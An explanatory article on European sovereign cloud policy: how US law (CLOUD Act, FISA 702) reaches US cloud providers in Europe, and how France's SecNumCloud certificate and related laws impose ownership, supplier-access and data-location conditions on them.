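# European sovereign cloud rules, joint ventures and pledges as conditions on US cloud companies

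## US cloud companies, US law and what Europe wants from them

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that its seller presents as protected from foreign control. In Europe the term usually means protection from the United States, because three US companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, hold most of the European cloud market and must obey US law wherever their servers are. The industry calls such large providers hyperscalers.

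European authorities have tried several ways of setting terms for US cloud companies. The current version of a French security certificate, from 2022, requires providers to be immune from any non-EU law that could compel access to customers' data. French companies have formed joint ventures that run Google's and Microsoft's software in their own data centres. The US companies made public pledges in 2025, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. These arrangements protect against different things, so it helps to know first what a cloud company can do to its customers and what the US government can make it do.

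### What a cloud provider controls

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over a network, on demand. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on the Commission's proposal, sorts cloud services by what the customer rents, following the EU's cybersecurity agency. Infrastructure customers get virtual computers and install their own operating systems on them. Platform customers get tools for building and running applications. Application customers get finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing program.

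In all three cases the provider runs the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides the hardware among thousands of customers. It writes the updates to that software and decides when to install them. Its engineers hold administrator accounts, which let them access the system to repair it. Unless the customer arranges otherwise, the provider usually also keeps the encryption keys, the secret numbers that make scrambled data readable again. A hospital that rents bare virtual computers controls more of its system than one that rents finished software for email and document storage, but neither could carry on for long if the provider stopped cooperating.

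Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 70% of the European market. All European providers together had 15%, down from 29% in 2017, and the two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. European providers' local revenues more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, "over 70%" for three non-EU hyperscalers. Worldwide, Amazon had 28%, Microsoft 20% and Google 15% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Their combined worldwide share of 63% is somewhat lower than their share in Europe.

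Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, doubts that this will change. US providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for a European challenger. That probably partly explains why governments have put so much effort into imposing conditions on the US companies, while also supporting European ones.

### Orders from police and prosecutors

The two US statutes that matter most here are the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which criminal investigators use, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which intelligence agencies use. The fullest European account of both is an opinion that legal scholars at the University of Cologne wrote for the German interior ministry. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch dates it to March 2025. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*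 reported that the ministry had not published the opinion and that it became public through a freedom-of-information request.

The Stored Communications Act lets US law enforcement compel companies to hand over data if they provide electronic communications services or offer storage or processing to the public. Cloud providers normally count as both. The data includes the contents of messages and stored documents, as well as account records. For messages up to 180 days old, investigators need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. For older messages and stored documents, the statute also allows a subpoena or another court order if the customer is notified, though investigators can often get that notice delayed. The FBI can also demand subscriber, billing and transaction records, but not content, through a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's prior approval.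 It issued 11,158 of these letters in 2023.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 amended the 1986 statute to settle whether US warrants reach data stored abroad. US investigators had obtained a warrant for an email account whose contents Microsoft's Irish subsidiary stored in Ireland. Microsoft objected that the warrant could not reach data held there. It lost at first but won on appeal in 2016, because US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The section it added to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot.

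The US government presents this as a restoration. *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a U.S. Department of Justice white paper, says the Act is meant to give foreign partners faster access to evidence held by US-based providers. In announcing the paper, the department added that the Act put no new companies under US jurisdiction and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. That may well be right as legal history, but it offers little comfort to European customers, who object to the power itself, whether it dates from 2018 or from long before.

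### Why the location of the server does not settle the matter

The control test is much older than cloud computing. In *First National City Bank of New York v. Internal Revenue Service* (1959), the US tax authority wanted a New York bank's records on a Panamanian company. The bank argued that the records were at its branch in Panama and therefore outside its possession, custody or control. The appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that if an officer of the bank had the power to have the branch's records sent to head office for any business purpose, the bank had enough control to send for them when the government asked.

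Nine years later the same bank argued that producing certain records would expose it to liability in Germany. The court weighed the interests of the two countries, among other factors, and ruled against the bank because it faced only civil claims under German law, not criminal penalties. By that reasoning, a European law with harsher penalties might give a company a stronger defense, though nobody can say how much stronger.

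US courts still disagree about what control of data means. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, others whether it has the practical ability. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, takes the cautious view that either is enough. Both it and *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), a law article that Peter Swire of Georgia Tech co-wrote, treat control rather than the data's location as the deciding factor under the CLOUD Act.

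Suppose a hospital in Lyon keeps its patients' records with the French subsidiary of a US cloud company, in a data centre outside Paris. A US prosecutor investigating one of the patients obtains a warrant and serves it on the parent company in the United States. The parent can instruct the subsidiary's managers, and perhaps its own engineers can copy the files remotely. Under the 1959 reasoning, that gives the parent control of the records, even though the server is in France and the subsidiary is registered there. If the parent refuses to hand them over, a US court can fine it or impose criminal sanctions.

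The CLOUD Act gives companies a right to object to a disclosure that would break another country's law, but only if that country has a data-access agreement with the United States. When the University of Cologne scholars wrote, only the United Kingdom and Australia had signed one. Negotiations with the EU had not produced an agreement, so the company in the Lyon case can rely, at most, on the kind of balancing that failed in 1968.

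The hospital's best technical defence is to encrypt the records with keys that the provider never holds. The Cologne scholars think that a provider without keys would probably lack "control" under the statute, and they find nothing in it that forbids this arrangement. But they doubt that it is safe for the provider, because US procedural law punishes parties that fail to preserve evidence, and a court might hold that a company that regularly receives orders had a duty to keep the data readable. This doubt deserves less weight than the rest of their opinion, because it rests on rules from civil litigation, the supporting precedent is a securities suit, and the scholars themselves leave the question open. There is also a practical difficulty. Software has to decrypt records to search or analyse them, so customer-held keys work well for an archive but much less well for the system that doctors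 use all day.

### Orders from intelligence agencies

Section 702, which Congress first passed in 2008, requires no warrant for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence draw up a certification, valid for up to a year, that lists categories of foreign intelligence to collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification in closed session but does not rule on individual targets. The government then picks the targets, who must be non-Americans it reasonably believes to be abroad, and directs providers to hand over the targets' communications.

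The categories are wide. Besides terrorism, weapons and espionage, they include information about a foreign state that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, which could cover much of what European ministries write to each other. A provider can challenge a directive before the same court, and risks punishment for contempt if it ignores the ruling. Section 702 gives providers no right to object that compliance would break foreign law.

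In 2022 a company that ran a data centre for cloud services received a directive and argued that it was not the kind of provider the law described. The court agreed and blocked the directive. In 2024 Congress extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempted hospitals, libraries, hotels and restaurants. The exemption does not help the hospital in Lyon, because the order would go to the cloud company.

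Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress missed the renewal deadline, according to Shutt in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The statute lets collection continue until the court's existing certification expires, and companies are still legally required to comply, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter piece from November 2026, says that certification ends on 17 March 2027 and that Congress is still divided over how to renew the law. It also reports testimony by the director of national intelligence that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. A European buyer would be unwise to assume the lapse has ended the risk.

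US agencies also collect data abroad under Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which places no duties on companies. The National Security Agency has confirmed that this collection includes exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications infrastructure. Rules about who owns a cloud provider cannot prevent that, though good security might.

### How far US jurisdiction reaches European companies

The University of Cologne scholars conclude that whether a European provider falls under US jurisdiction depends on its dealings with the United States. US courts distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction over a foreign company. General jurisdiction covers all types of claims and requires strong ties to the country. A US subsidiary alone is not enough, as the Supreme Court held in a 2014 case against the German carmaker Daimler, but a US branch of the parent company might be. Specific jurisdiction covers only disputes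 that arise from what the company does in the United States, and much weaker ties can establish it.

The example that the scholars use is *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, from 2018. Scrutinizer, a German IT company, had no office, sales network or staff in the United States. It had an English-language website, 156 US customers over about four years and less than $200,000 in US revenue. The court held that it could expect to face a suit there. (The opinion credits the ruling to the Supreme Court, but its own footnote shows a regional appeals court, the First Circuit, so the precedent is weaker than the text suggests.)

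Not every European cloud company with a US customer is as exposed to US law as Microsoft. Specific jurisdiction covers the business that a company does in the United States, and the records of a hospital in Lyon have no obvious connection with that business. Companies with a real establishment on US soil are more exposed, because a court can seize their assets there. Stephen Vladeck, a US law professor who wrote an earlier opinion for Germany's data protection authorities, found it hard to imagine how the government would enforce a section 702 order against a company with no US presence, and the Cologne scholars agree. In its summary of Vladeck's findings, the authorities' joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2022), warned that even a minor communications service unrelated to a company's main business could bring all of the company's data within section 702.

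Both opinions interpret statutes and precedents, and neither measures how often US authorities have used these powers on European public data, which matters for anyone deciding how much to pay for protection. They do establish that a company can be more or less immune from US law, and that European ownership increases its immunity without guaranteeing full immunity.

### Four separate risks

The European debate has focused mostly on compelled access to data, the risk that the CLOUD Act and section 702 create. A US company can pose three other problems for its customers, and a measure that addresses one of the four may not help with the others.

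The US government could use sanctions or export controls to make a provider stop serving a customer. The 2025 dispute over the Microsoft email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor made fears of such an order concrete. The European Commission refers to "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" that could disrupt services. Encryption does not protect against this, since a hospital that holds its own keys still cannot open its records if the provider has switched off the system that stores them.

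Losing updates disrupts a service more slowly than a shutdown does. Suppose a European company runs US software in its own data centre with its own staff, and the US supplier cannot switch anything off. The supplier can still stop sending new versions, or a government can forbid it to send them. The service would keep working at first, probably for some months. But attackers keep finding flaws in the software, and nobody outside the supplier may be able to repair them all, so the operator eventually has to choose between running an unsafe service and shutting it down. How long that takes is one of the more important things to know about any sovereign cloud that runs on licensed US software.

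The last risk, commercial lock-in, does not depend on government action. A customer that has built its systems around one provider's tools finds it slow and expensive to leave, so the provider can raise prices or change terms. The EU treats this as a matter for competition law. Its Data Act sets rules to make switching easier, and in November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Two concern whether particular providers should face that law's obligations, and the third concerns whether the law suits the cloud market. Lock-in also makes the other three risks worse, because a customer that cannot switch quickly is more exposed to them.

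### Certificates, purchasing rules and promises

A European government can attach conditions to the business that US companies want in Europe, although it cannot repeal the CLOUD Act. It has three main ways of attaching them.

A certificate is a public authority's confirmation that a named service meets a written list of requirements. Someone outside the provider checks the service before the authority grants the certificate, and the authority can withdraw it later. Certification is not compulsory by itself, so providers can still sell uncertified services and customers can still buy them.

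A purchasing rule tells public bodies, such as ministries and hospitals, which services they may buy for which data, or what to favour when they compare bids. It doesn't bind providers, who can ignore it and lose the sale. Its force therefore depends on how much public money it covers and whether buyers can obtain exemptions. Purchasing rules often use the certificate as their test, so that buyers don't have to judge a provider's ownership and engineering themselves. The European Commission proposes combining the two across the EU. Cloud services would be audited for their level of sovereignty, and member states would have to work out which level each public use needs.

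A company that makes a promise sets the terms itself. It can do so quickly, and it can offer things that no regulator has the power to demand, such as a commitment to fight an order in the US courts. Customers can sue over a breach if the promise is in a contract, but if it is only in a blog post or a speech, they rely mostly on the company's concern for its reputation. In both cases, the company can promise only what US law allows. It can promise to contest an order, but if it loses, it has to comply or take the penalty.

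## SecNumCloud: what the French certificate requires

SecNumCloud is a French security certificate for cloud services. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, writes the requirements and decides which services meet them. French law requires state bodies to use certified services for some of their sensitive data, so the certificate matters to any company that wants the French government as a customer.

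SecNumCloud began as a strict but fairly ordinary security standard. ANSSI published a first text for comment in 2014 and the first version that providers could use in December 2016. The agency took the structure from ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and added its own requirements. Version 3.2, dated 8 March 2022 and still in force, added protection from foreign law.

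The text of that version is ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). According to the LeMagIT article *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel de sécurité*, it has 263 requirements in 15 chapters, which break down into 1,200 checkpoints. Many of them are things a careful provider would do anyway, such as making daily backups and keeping logs for six months. The conditions that shut out US companies are in section 19.6, on protection from non-European law. Several technical clauses elsewhere give that section its practical effect.

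### Who may own the provider

Clause 19.6.a requires the provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state, which need not be France. A US company could easily meet this condition by setting up a subsidiary in Paris, so clause 19.6.b deals with shareholders.

Under SecNumCloud, no single non-EU entity may hold more than 24% of a provider's capital or voting rights, directly or indirectly, and all non-EU entities together may not hold more than 39%. An entity counts as non-EU if its registered office, central administration or main establishment is outside the Union. ANSSI gives no reason for the figures. The 39% may come from French company law, which presumes that a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes controls a company if nobody else holds more.

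Suppose a cloud provider in Lille has three shareholders: a French telecoms group with 62%, a US cloud company with 24% and a Canadian pension fund with 14%. The provider passes. The US company is exactly at the individual ceiling, and the two non-EU holders have 38% between them. Now suppose the US company buys another two points from the French group. It holds 26%, the non-EU total rises to 40%, and the provider fails on both counts, although the French group still owns 60% of it. (The French text joins the two ceilings with "and", and a determined lawyer might argue that it forbids only breaking both at once. The natural reading is that each ceiling applies separately.)

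A subsidiary that a US company owns outright falls far short of the requirements. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the French government made no exception for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. It wrote that to get the certificate, any AWS service would have to meet the criteria of version 3.2, including those on non-European law.

The ceilings are looser for listed companies. Non-EU shareholders in a listed company count only if they have declared their stake under the French commercial code, which requires declaration from 5%. If non-EU investors hold 45% of a listed provider, mostly in stakes of 1% or 2%, and the only declared stake is 8%, then only that 8% counts. Leaving out the other 37% probably matters little for the purpose of the rule, because many small investors are in no position to order a company to hand over its customers' files.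 The treatment of indirect holdings is less clear. A US company might own 40% of a Luxembourg holding company that owns half of the provider, and ANSSI offers no formula for calculating the US company's share.

Because shareholders can also gain power by contract, the same clause bars non-EU shareholders, individually or together, from having a veto under a contract or the articles of association, and from appointing most members of the provider's management or supervisory bodies. If the US company in Lille held its 24% under an agreement that required its consent to the annual budget, the provider would fail this requirement.

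These rules fit how US courts think about control, because a shareholder with 24% and no veto can't instruct the provider to hand over records. But the rules only cover the provider's corporate owners. Section 19.6 doesn't stop a certified provider from having American customers or opening a US branch, and the University of Cologne scholars found that such dealings can bring a European company itself under US jurisdiction.

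Clause 5.3.d of ANSSI's SecNumCloud standard requires every provider to list the residual risks from non-European laws aimed at collecting customers' data without their consent. Customers can also ask for the provider's assessment of the risk that foreign law applies to their data. ANSSI's leaflet for applicants, *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud*, promises that only European law will apply. If that were strictly true, providers would have no such residual risks to list. Buyers should rely on the standard, because it is the document evaluators use.

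### Suppliers from outside the EU

ANSSI allows non-European software, but clause 19.6.c restricts the outside companies a provider relies on, including subcontractors. If such a company is based outside the EU, or belongs to or is controlled by a company that is, it must have no technical means of obtaining the data in the service. This data includes what customers store and technical data that contains information about customers, such as logs, lists of users and administrators, and access settings.

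This clause allows for the French joint ventures that run Google's and Microsoft's software. A US company may write the software, send updates and collect a licence fee, as long as it cannot access the running service. If a US court orders it to produce a French hospital's records, it can truthfully answer that it cannot get them. US courts may also ask whether the company has a legal right to the data. The standard at least partly addresses this by requiring the service agreement to bar the provider from disclosing anything about the service to third parties without the customer's written permission.

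To protect continuity of service, clause 19.6.d requires any such supplier to guarantee the provider "une autonomie d'exploitation continue" (continuous operational autonomy), unless the supplier itself has the SecNumCloud certificate. ANSSI defines operational autonomy as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two outside companies. Requiring two makes sense because a provider with only one alternative would swap one dependence for another.

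If the US supplier stops providing support, the Lille provider must be able to restart failed servers, restore a corrupted database and add machines without its help. For common open-source software, it could probably hire any of several firms to do that. For a hyperscaler's own cloud platform, probably no two outside firms would know the system well enough, so the provider would have to train its own engineers. Other clauses require the provider to keep an offline backup of the infrastructure's configuration and a history of software versions complete enough to rebuild the system as it stood on a given date.

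The definition does not specify how long the service must continue, though. It covers maintaining the service, with no mention of writing new versions or fixing newly discovered flaws in the supplier's code. It also does not require the two alternative companies to be European, although a non-EU company that took on the work would still fall under the ban on access to data.

Clause 19.6.e requires the service to respect fundamental rights and the values of the Union, and allows evaluators to take into account the provider's links with a foreign government or public body. This is much vaguer than a percentage limit on shareholdings, and it gives ANSSI some discretion over a company that has arranged its ownership to meet such limits. Clause 19.6.f gives the provider one month to formally tell customers about any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect its compliance with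 section 19.6.

### Controlling what goes in and out

SecNumCloud's technical clauses put the cloud provider in charge of each route between a US supplier and the running system. They are meant to back up contracts that say the supplier has no access to customers' data. Such a contract is not enough by itself, because the supplier's software runs on every server and can send data out without a request from anyone.

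Updates are the main route into the infrastructure. Under clause 12.10, a new version of the software first goes to separate machines that the provider operates in a zone isolated from the rest of the infrastructure. There the provider must be able to check that the update and any installation tools that come with it are authentic (from the supplier and unaltered) and harmless, and to delete whatever it doesn't accept. The inspection system keeps logs and must be open to a code audit. Other clauses require the provider to try out each change in a test environment before it reaches customers.

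An update's authenticity is easy to check because suppliers sign their updates digitally. It is harder to establish that the update is harmless, since a cloud platform contains an enormous amount of code and a well-hidden function would probably get past most inspections. ANSSI requires the capability to inspect updates but does not specify how deep the inspection must go, and the code audit applies to the inspection system, not to the supplier's software. Clause 12.10 should be good at stopping forged or obviously malicious updates, but it offers much less protection if a government secretly orders a supplier to plant something subtle.

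Clause 12.14, on outgoing data, matters partly because a hidden function is of little use for spying unless it can send something out. Some data, such as billing information or the logs a supplier needs to investigate a fault, may leave for legitimate reasons. If the software crashes while a doctor has a patient's file open, the error report it produces for the supplier's engineers may contain part of the file. The provider must be able to inspect the report and remove confidential data before the report leaves. This must again happen on separate machines that the provider itself runs, with logs and the possibility of a code audit.

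Suppliers can also gain access through remote support, when one of their engineers has to connect to fix a fault that the provider's staff can't. Clause 12.13 requires the provider first to check whether the engineer has passed the same background checks as the provider's most privileged administrators. An engineer who hasn't may connect only through a secure gateway, while someone who has passed the checks watches in real time and can ask for explanations, approve an action or block it. The provider must log everything and withdraw the access when the work is done.

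The arrangement depends on an observer who understands the system well enough to stop a command that copies a customer's database. An observer without that knowledge will probably approve whatever the expert proposes. Supervision therefore requires much the same in-house skills as operational autonomy.

The neighbouring clauses are more routine. Clause 12.11 requires the provider to track newly discovered flaws in the software it uses and deal with the resulting risks. Clause 12.12 requires administrators to work from dedicated, specially secured computers.

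Clause 19.2 requires the provider to store and process customers' data and technical data in the EU, and to administer and monitor the service from there. Customer support staff may work from outside the EU if the provider lists what they can do and controls and supervises their access from inside it. If helping a customer means looking at the customer's data, clause 9.7 requires the customer's explicit consent and a background check on the person who gets access. A support engineer outside the EU must also work through a supervised gateway. The provider has to log remote maintenance by a US engineer as administration, so it isn't obvious how this maintenance fits with the rule on administering from the EU. Presumably it is allowed because the supervisor in Europe can block each action.

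SecNumCloud's location rule keeps the machines and the people who control them within reach of European courts and ANSSI's auditors. For a similar reason, clause 10.6 requires the digital certificates that the machines use to identify one another to come from an authority in an EU member state. Storing data in the EU does not protect it from a US warrant, however, because the CLOUD Act covers data that a provider keeps abroad.

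Clause 15.2 requires the provider to write audit rights into its contract with every company that helps deliver the service, explicitly including developers, so that the evaluation body can check whether these companies meet the standard too. They must also commit to a level of security at least equal to the provider's own. France has no power to send auditors into a US software company, but it can refuse the certificate to any provider whose US supplier won't let them in. Of all the clauses, this one probably comes closest to placing a duty on the US company itself, which accepts that duty by signing a commercial contract.

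### Objections to the 2021 draft

ANSSI circulated a draft of the new version in 2021. That November, BSA, a Washington-based trade association for the software industry, sent a detailed response (BSA 2021). The response lists Microsoft, IBM and Oracle among BSA's members, but not Amazon or Google. BSA argued that the new rules would narrow customers' choice and raise the cost of compliance without improving security. It also asked ANSSI to align the rules with EUCS, the EU-wide cloud certificate then in preparation.

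BSA's practical objections were more persuasive. The draft required anyone who accessed customers' data for technical support, or who carried out remote maintenance, to be in the EU. BSA pointed out that round-the-clock support depends on staff in several time zones, for European companies with teams abroad as well as for American ones. It also objected that listed companies have limited knowledge of who owns their shares, and that ownership changes constantly.

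BSA argued that how a provider protects data matters more than where it stores it. Keeping copies in several regions guards against physical disasters, and security teams spot attacks sooner if they can see traffic worldwide. These points are sound, but they don't address the concern about court orders that led to the revision.

The most far-reaching objections were legal. BSA argued that the limits on share ownership broke France's commitments at the World Trade Organization to treat foreign service suppliers no worse than domestic ones. It also cited EU law on public procurement and on services, and concluded that the certificate would be highly open to challenge in court. But BSA acknowledged that trade rules leave room for legitimate public policy, and a government would surely rely on that. The argument is also weaker against a voluntary certificate, which doesn't stop anyone from selling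 uncertified services in France, than against a law that makes the certificate compulsory for certain purchases.

ANSSI answered with the final text. Comparing it with the draft clauses that BSA quoted shows what the agency gave up and what it kept.

| Subject | Draft, 2021 | Final text, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal risks the provider must list (5.3.d) | Risks from "extraterritorial" laws | Risks from non-European laws |
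| Support staff with access to customers' data (9.7) | Must be in the EU | Must pass background checks; live supervision if outside the EU |
| Remote maintenance (12.13) | Must be done by people in the EU | Background checks, or else live supervision |
| Storage and administration in the EU (19.2) | Required | Unchanged |
| Registered office, central administration, main establishment (19.6.a) | One of the three in the EU | All three in the EU |
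| Non-EU shareholdings (19.6.b) | 24% for one holder, 39% together | Same ceilings; for listed shares, only declared holders count |
| Vetoes and board majorities (19.6.b) | No non-EU holder may have them individually | Nor may non-EU holders have them collectively |
| Non-EU suppliers (19.6.c) | No "practical" ability to obtain data | No technical means of obtaining data |

ANSSI replaced the rule on engineers' location, which the industry had shown to be unworkable, with checks on who the engineers are and what they do. On ownership, it conceded only the point about listed shares and tightened two other conditions.

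BSA had complained that "extraterritorial" laws in clause 5.3.d would include France's own intelligence law of 2015, but it had also praised the neutral wording for not singling out any country. ANSSI resolved the complaint by limiting the clause to non-European laws, which removed the neutrality BSA had praised. It also softened the title of section 19.6 from "immunity" to non-EU law to "protection" against it. People still talk of an immunity requirement, but "protection" is closer to what the clauses can provide.

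### From application to certificate

According to ANSSI's leaflet, certification has four steps: the provider applies, the parties agree how the evaluation will proceed, an outside evaluation centre approved by ANSSI carries it out, and ANSSI decides. The industry labels the milestones J0 (the application) to J3 (the decision). Getting from J0 to J3 takes two to three years of preparation, audits and paperwork, according to LeMagIT. Oodrive, the first company to get the certificate, started in 2016 and took almost three years.

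Before the formal evaluation, the provider must have a separate, ANSSI-approved security firm carry out an initial review. For most kinds of service, the firm reviews the system's configuration and runs a penetration test, trying to break in through the interfaces that customers use to manage the service. For finished applications, it also tests the end-user interface and reads the source code of the security functions. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, which describes the process from the evaluator's side, explains that the evaluation centre then works through a grid of requirements with a minimum, non-exhaustive set of checks for each.

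The provider chooses and hires the firm that audits its security, which is a common weakness of audits. SecNumCloud limits this weakness by having ANSSI decide which firms may do the work and whether to grant the certificate. Customers' contracts must also authorise ANSSI and the evaluation body to audit the service.

The certificate lasts at most three years, and the evaluators review a third of the certified scope each year. The provider must also run a three-year audit programme, with at least one audit a year by an approved firm. The programme must include a check of a sample of the infrastructure's configuration, penetration tests and, if the provider writes its own software, a review of the security functions' code.

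A major change triggers an additional independent review, which covers architecture, organisation, physical security and configuration, as well as a new penetration test. ANSSI defines a major change broadly, as any planned action that could compromise the service's security. Its examples include a reorganisation and a new infrastructure component.

Customers can complain to ANSSI if they think a certified provider has broken the rules. After an investigation, the agency can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope. A provider that loses it must let customers cancel their contracts without penalty. Losing the certificate is a serious threat to a company that sought it in order to sell to the state, and it can happen without anyone winning a lawsuit.

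Providers pass on the costs of certification in their prices, which LeMagIT reports are generally about 30% above the market. The article gives no source, so the figure is best treated as a rough trade estimate. The time certification takes is another drawback. Scaleway, a French provider still being audited in July 2026, plans to open six to ten new data-centre zones a year in Europe. Its security director, Stéphane Gomez, said this pace was somewhat at odds with the existing certification process. Renan Choyer of ANSSI replied that some applicants now meet the security objectives by automating as much of the process as they can.

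In December 2022, ANSSI (2022) offered selected companies a support programme partly funded by the national investment plan France 2030. The programme starts with an audit of how far the company is from meeting the standard and ends with help with the application.

For most of the certificate's history, few companies held it. In July 2026, Choyer put the number at 11, with about three times as many in the process. A few months earlier, the figure given at an Assemblée nationale hearing with the Court of Auditors was 17 service providers. The two figures probably count different things. S3NS, the French joint venture that runs Google's software, has held the certificate since 2025. The number of certified companies may grow faster now, because a company can build its application on an already certified platform and have only its own part evaluated.

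### What a certified service can still be exposed to

ANSSI certifies individual services, so a certified provider may also sell uncertified ones. The agency warns customers that choosing a provider from its list is not enough. They also have to insist that the contract describes the service as certified.

The standard protects customers' data from outsiders much better than from the provider. ANSSI acknowledges that the standard offers no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider, only contractual commitments. The provider must encrypt stored data, but it may hold the keys. A hospital that wants technical protection from the provider has to add encryption that the hospital controls, which is inconvenient for systems in daily use. A hospital may reasonably decide to trust a European provider that is immune from US orders, but that decision needs more thought if the provider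 has a US branch and many American customers.

Certification also doesn't settle whether a particular kind of data may go on the service. Health data and documents marked "Diffusion Restreinte", a French label for sensitive but unclassified information, have their own legal rules, which the customer must meet separately. The certificate does not entitle a provider to hold classified defence information. In its leaflet, ANSSI promises robustness against the most common cyberattacks, which is reasonable for a commercial service but much weaker than a promise of robustness against foreign intelligence agencies.

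French critics most often fault the standard for not addressing dependence on US technology. In a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament argued that S3NS and Bleu, its counterpart for Microsoft's software, appear French but still depend on American technology. He feared that certifying them would hold back truly European clouds. Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* similarly argues that certified services running on licensed non-European software could lose access to updates. Scaleway has an interest in this argument because it competes with the joint ventures, but the text of the standard supports it. The standard does not require the software to be European or its code to be open.

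Clause 5.1 of the standard requires providers to use stable software for which security fixes are available. If the US government forbade a US supplier to send updates, a provider using that supplier's software would no longer meet the clause once serious flaws appeared that nobody in France could repair. It could then lose its certificate while the service was still running, and its public customers would have to find another provider.

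## How French law made the certificate compulsory for state data

Between 2021 and 2026, France gradually required public bodies to use cloud services with a SecNumCloud certificate for some of the state's data, first through government circulars and then through a law, a decree and an order. The duty falls on the public bodies, not on the cloud providers, but few providers would spend two or three years getting certified if the state could just as easily buy cheaper, uncertified services.

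### The circulars

*Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Latombe, 2026), a report for the law committee of the National Assembly, traces the rules back to a circular of 5 July 2021, an instruction from the government to its own administration. The circular set out a doctrine called "cloud au centre" (cloud at the centre), under which administrations were to use cloud computing for new digital products and for existing ones undergoing major changes.

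Rule 9 of the doctrine covered particularly sensitive data, such as citizens' personal data, economic data about French companies and the applications civil servants work with. An administration could put such data on a commercial cloud only if the service had the SecNumCloud certificate, or a European equivalent, and was immune from non-EU law. The circular listed immunity separately because the certificate did not yet require it.

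A second circular, dated 31 May 2023, narrowed the rule to particularly sensitive data whose breach could harm public order, public security, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. It also explained how to apply for an exemption.

Ministries police their own compliance with such instructions, and they seem to have done so unevenly. In July 2025 a Senate inquiry concluded that the state could not guarantee the protection of its data, despite the stricter doctrine.

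Ministries also could not rely on ordinary procurement law to exclude US providers. That law forbids conditions on a bidder's nationality, partly because of France's commitments at the World Trade Organization. A buyer may require data to stay in the EU for security reasons, but only if the requirement is necessary and proportionate. Latombe points out that a buyer worried about foreign law would struggle to show this, because US law can still apply to data stored in Europe. Buyers can also invoke an exception for the state's essential interests, but only against a real and sufficiently serious threat, and they have to justify it case by case.

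### Article 31

Parliament turned the doctrine into law with article 31 of law 2024-449 of 21 May 2024, known as the SREN law. The article applies to state administrations and to the state's operators, the public bodies that carry out tasks for it. The budget bill for 2026 listed 431 operators. Article 31 also covers the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health research data, and certain other public interest groups, joint bodies set up by public and sometimes private partners. The article applies only when these bodies use a private cloud provider.

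The data must pass the same two-part test as in the 2023 circular. The first part covers secrets protected by law, including medical and business secrets, and data the state needs for its essential tasks. The second part concerns the harm a breach could do. A list of prison officers' home addresses would presumably pass both parts, since publishing it could put lives at risk. A ministry's canteen bookings might contain private information but would probably fail the second part, so the ministry could keep them on any cloud. The state's digital directorate published a guide with examples in February 2026, which should help, but much still depends on how each body classifies its data.

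For data that passes the test, the body must see to it ("veillent à ce") that the provider protects the data against access by foreign authorities, unless EU or national law authorises that access. Socialist members of parliament proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, to replace this verb with "guarantee". The existing wording may let a body argue that it took reasonable care.

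Only projects already under way when the article took effect can be exempted. The responsible minister grants exemptions with the prime minister's approval, and must give reasons and make the decision public. An exemption can last no more than 18 months after an "acceptable" alternative becomes available in France. The 2023 circular had defined an acceptable service fairly leniently, as one whose drawbacks the administration can tolerate or compensate for.

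### The decree of April 2026

Article 31 left the security criteria, including the limits on shareholdings, to a decree that was due within six months. According to a timetable published by the Assemblée nationale, the government planned to issue it in November 2024. The government sent a draft to the European Commission in January 2025, and the waiting period ended that April without objections. The draft then went to the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on decrees. The prime minister signed the decree on 14 April 2026, nearly 17 months late.

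In the meantime the government relied on another circular. Mondaq's *La circulaire Lecornu du 5 février 2026 réaffirme l'exigence d'un hébergement SecNumCloud* (2026) reports that the circular repeated the requirement to host particularly sensitive data, including health data, on SecNumCloud services. The circular also made digital sovereignty the second priority in the state's digital purchases, after how well a product does its job.

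The decree took effect on 17 April. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026), it names six public interest groups that must comply, including the digital health agency and the body that registers applications for social housing. The provider must use an ANSSI certificate, or an equivalent one from the EU or the European Economic Area, to prove that it meets the criteria.

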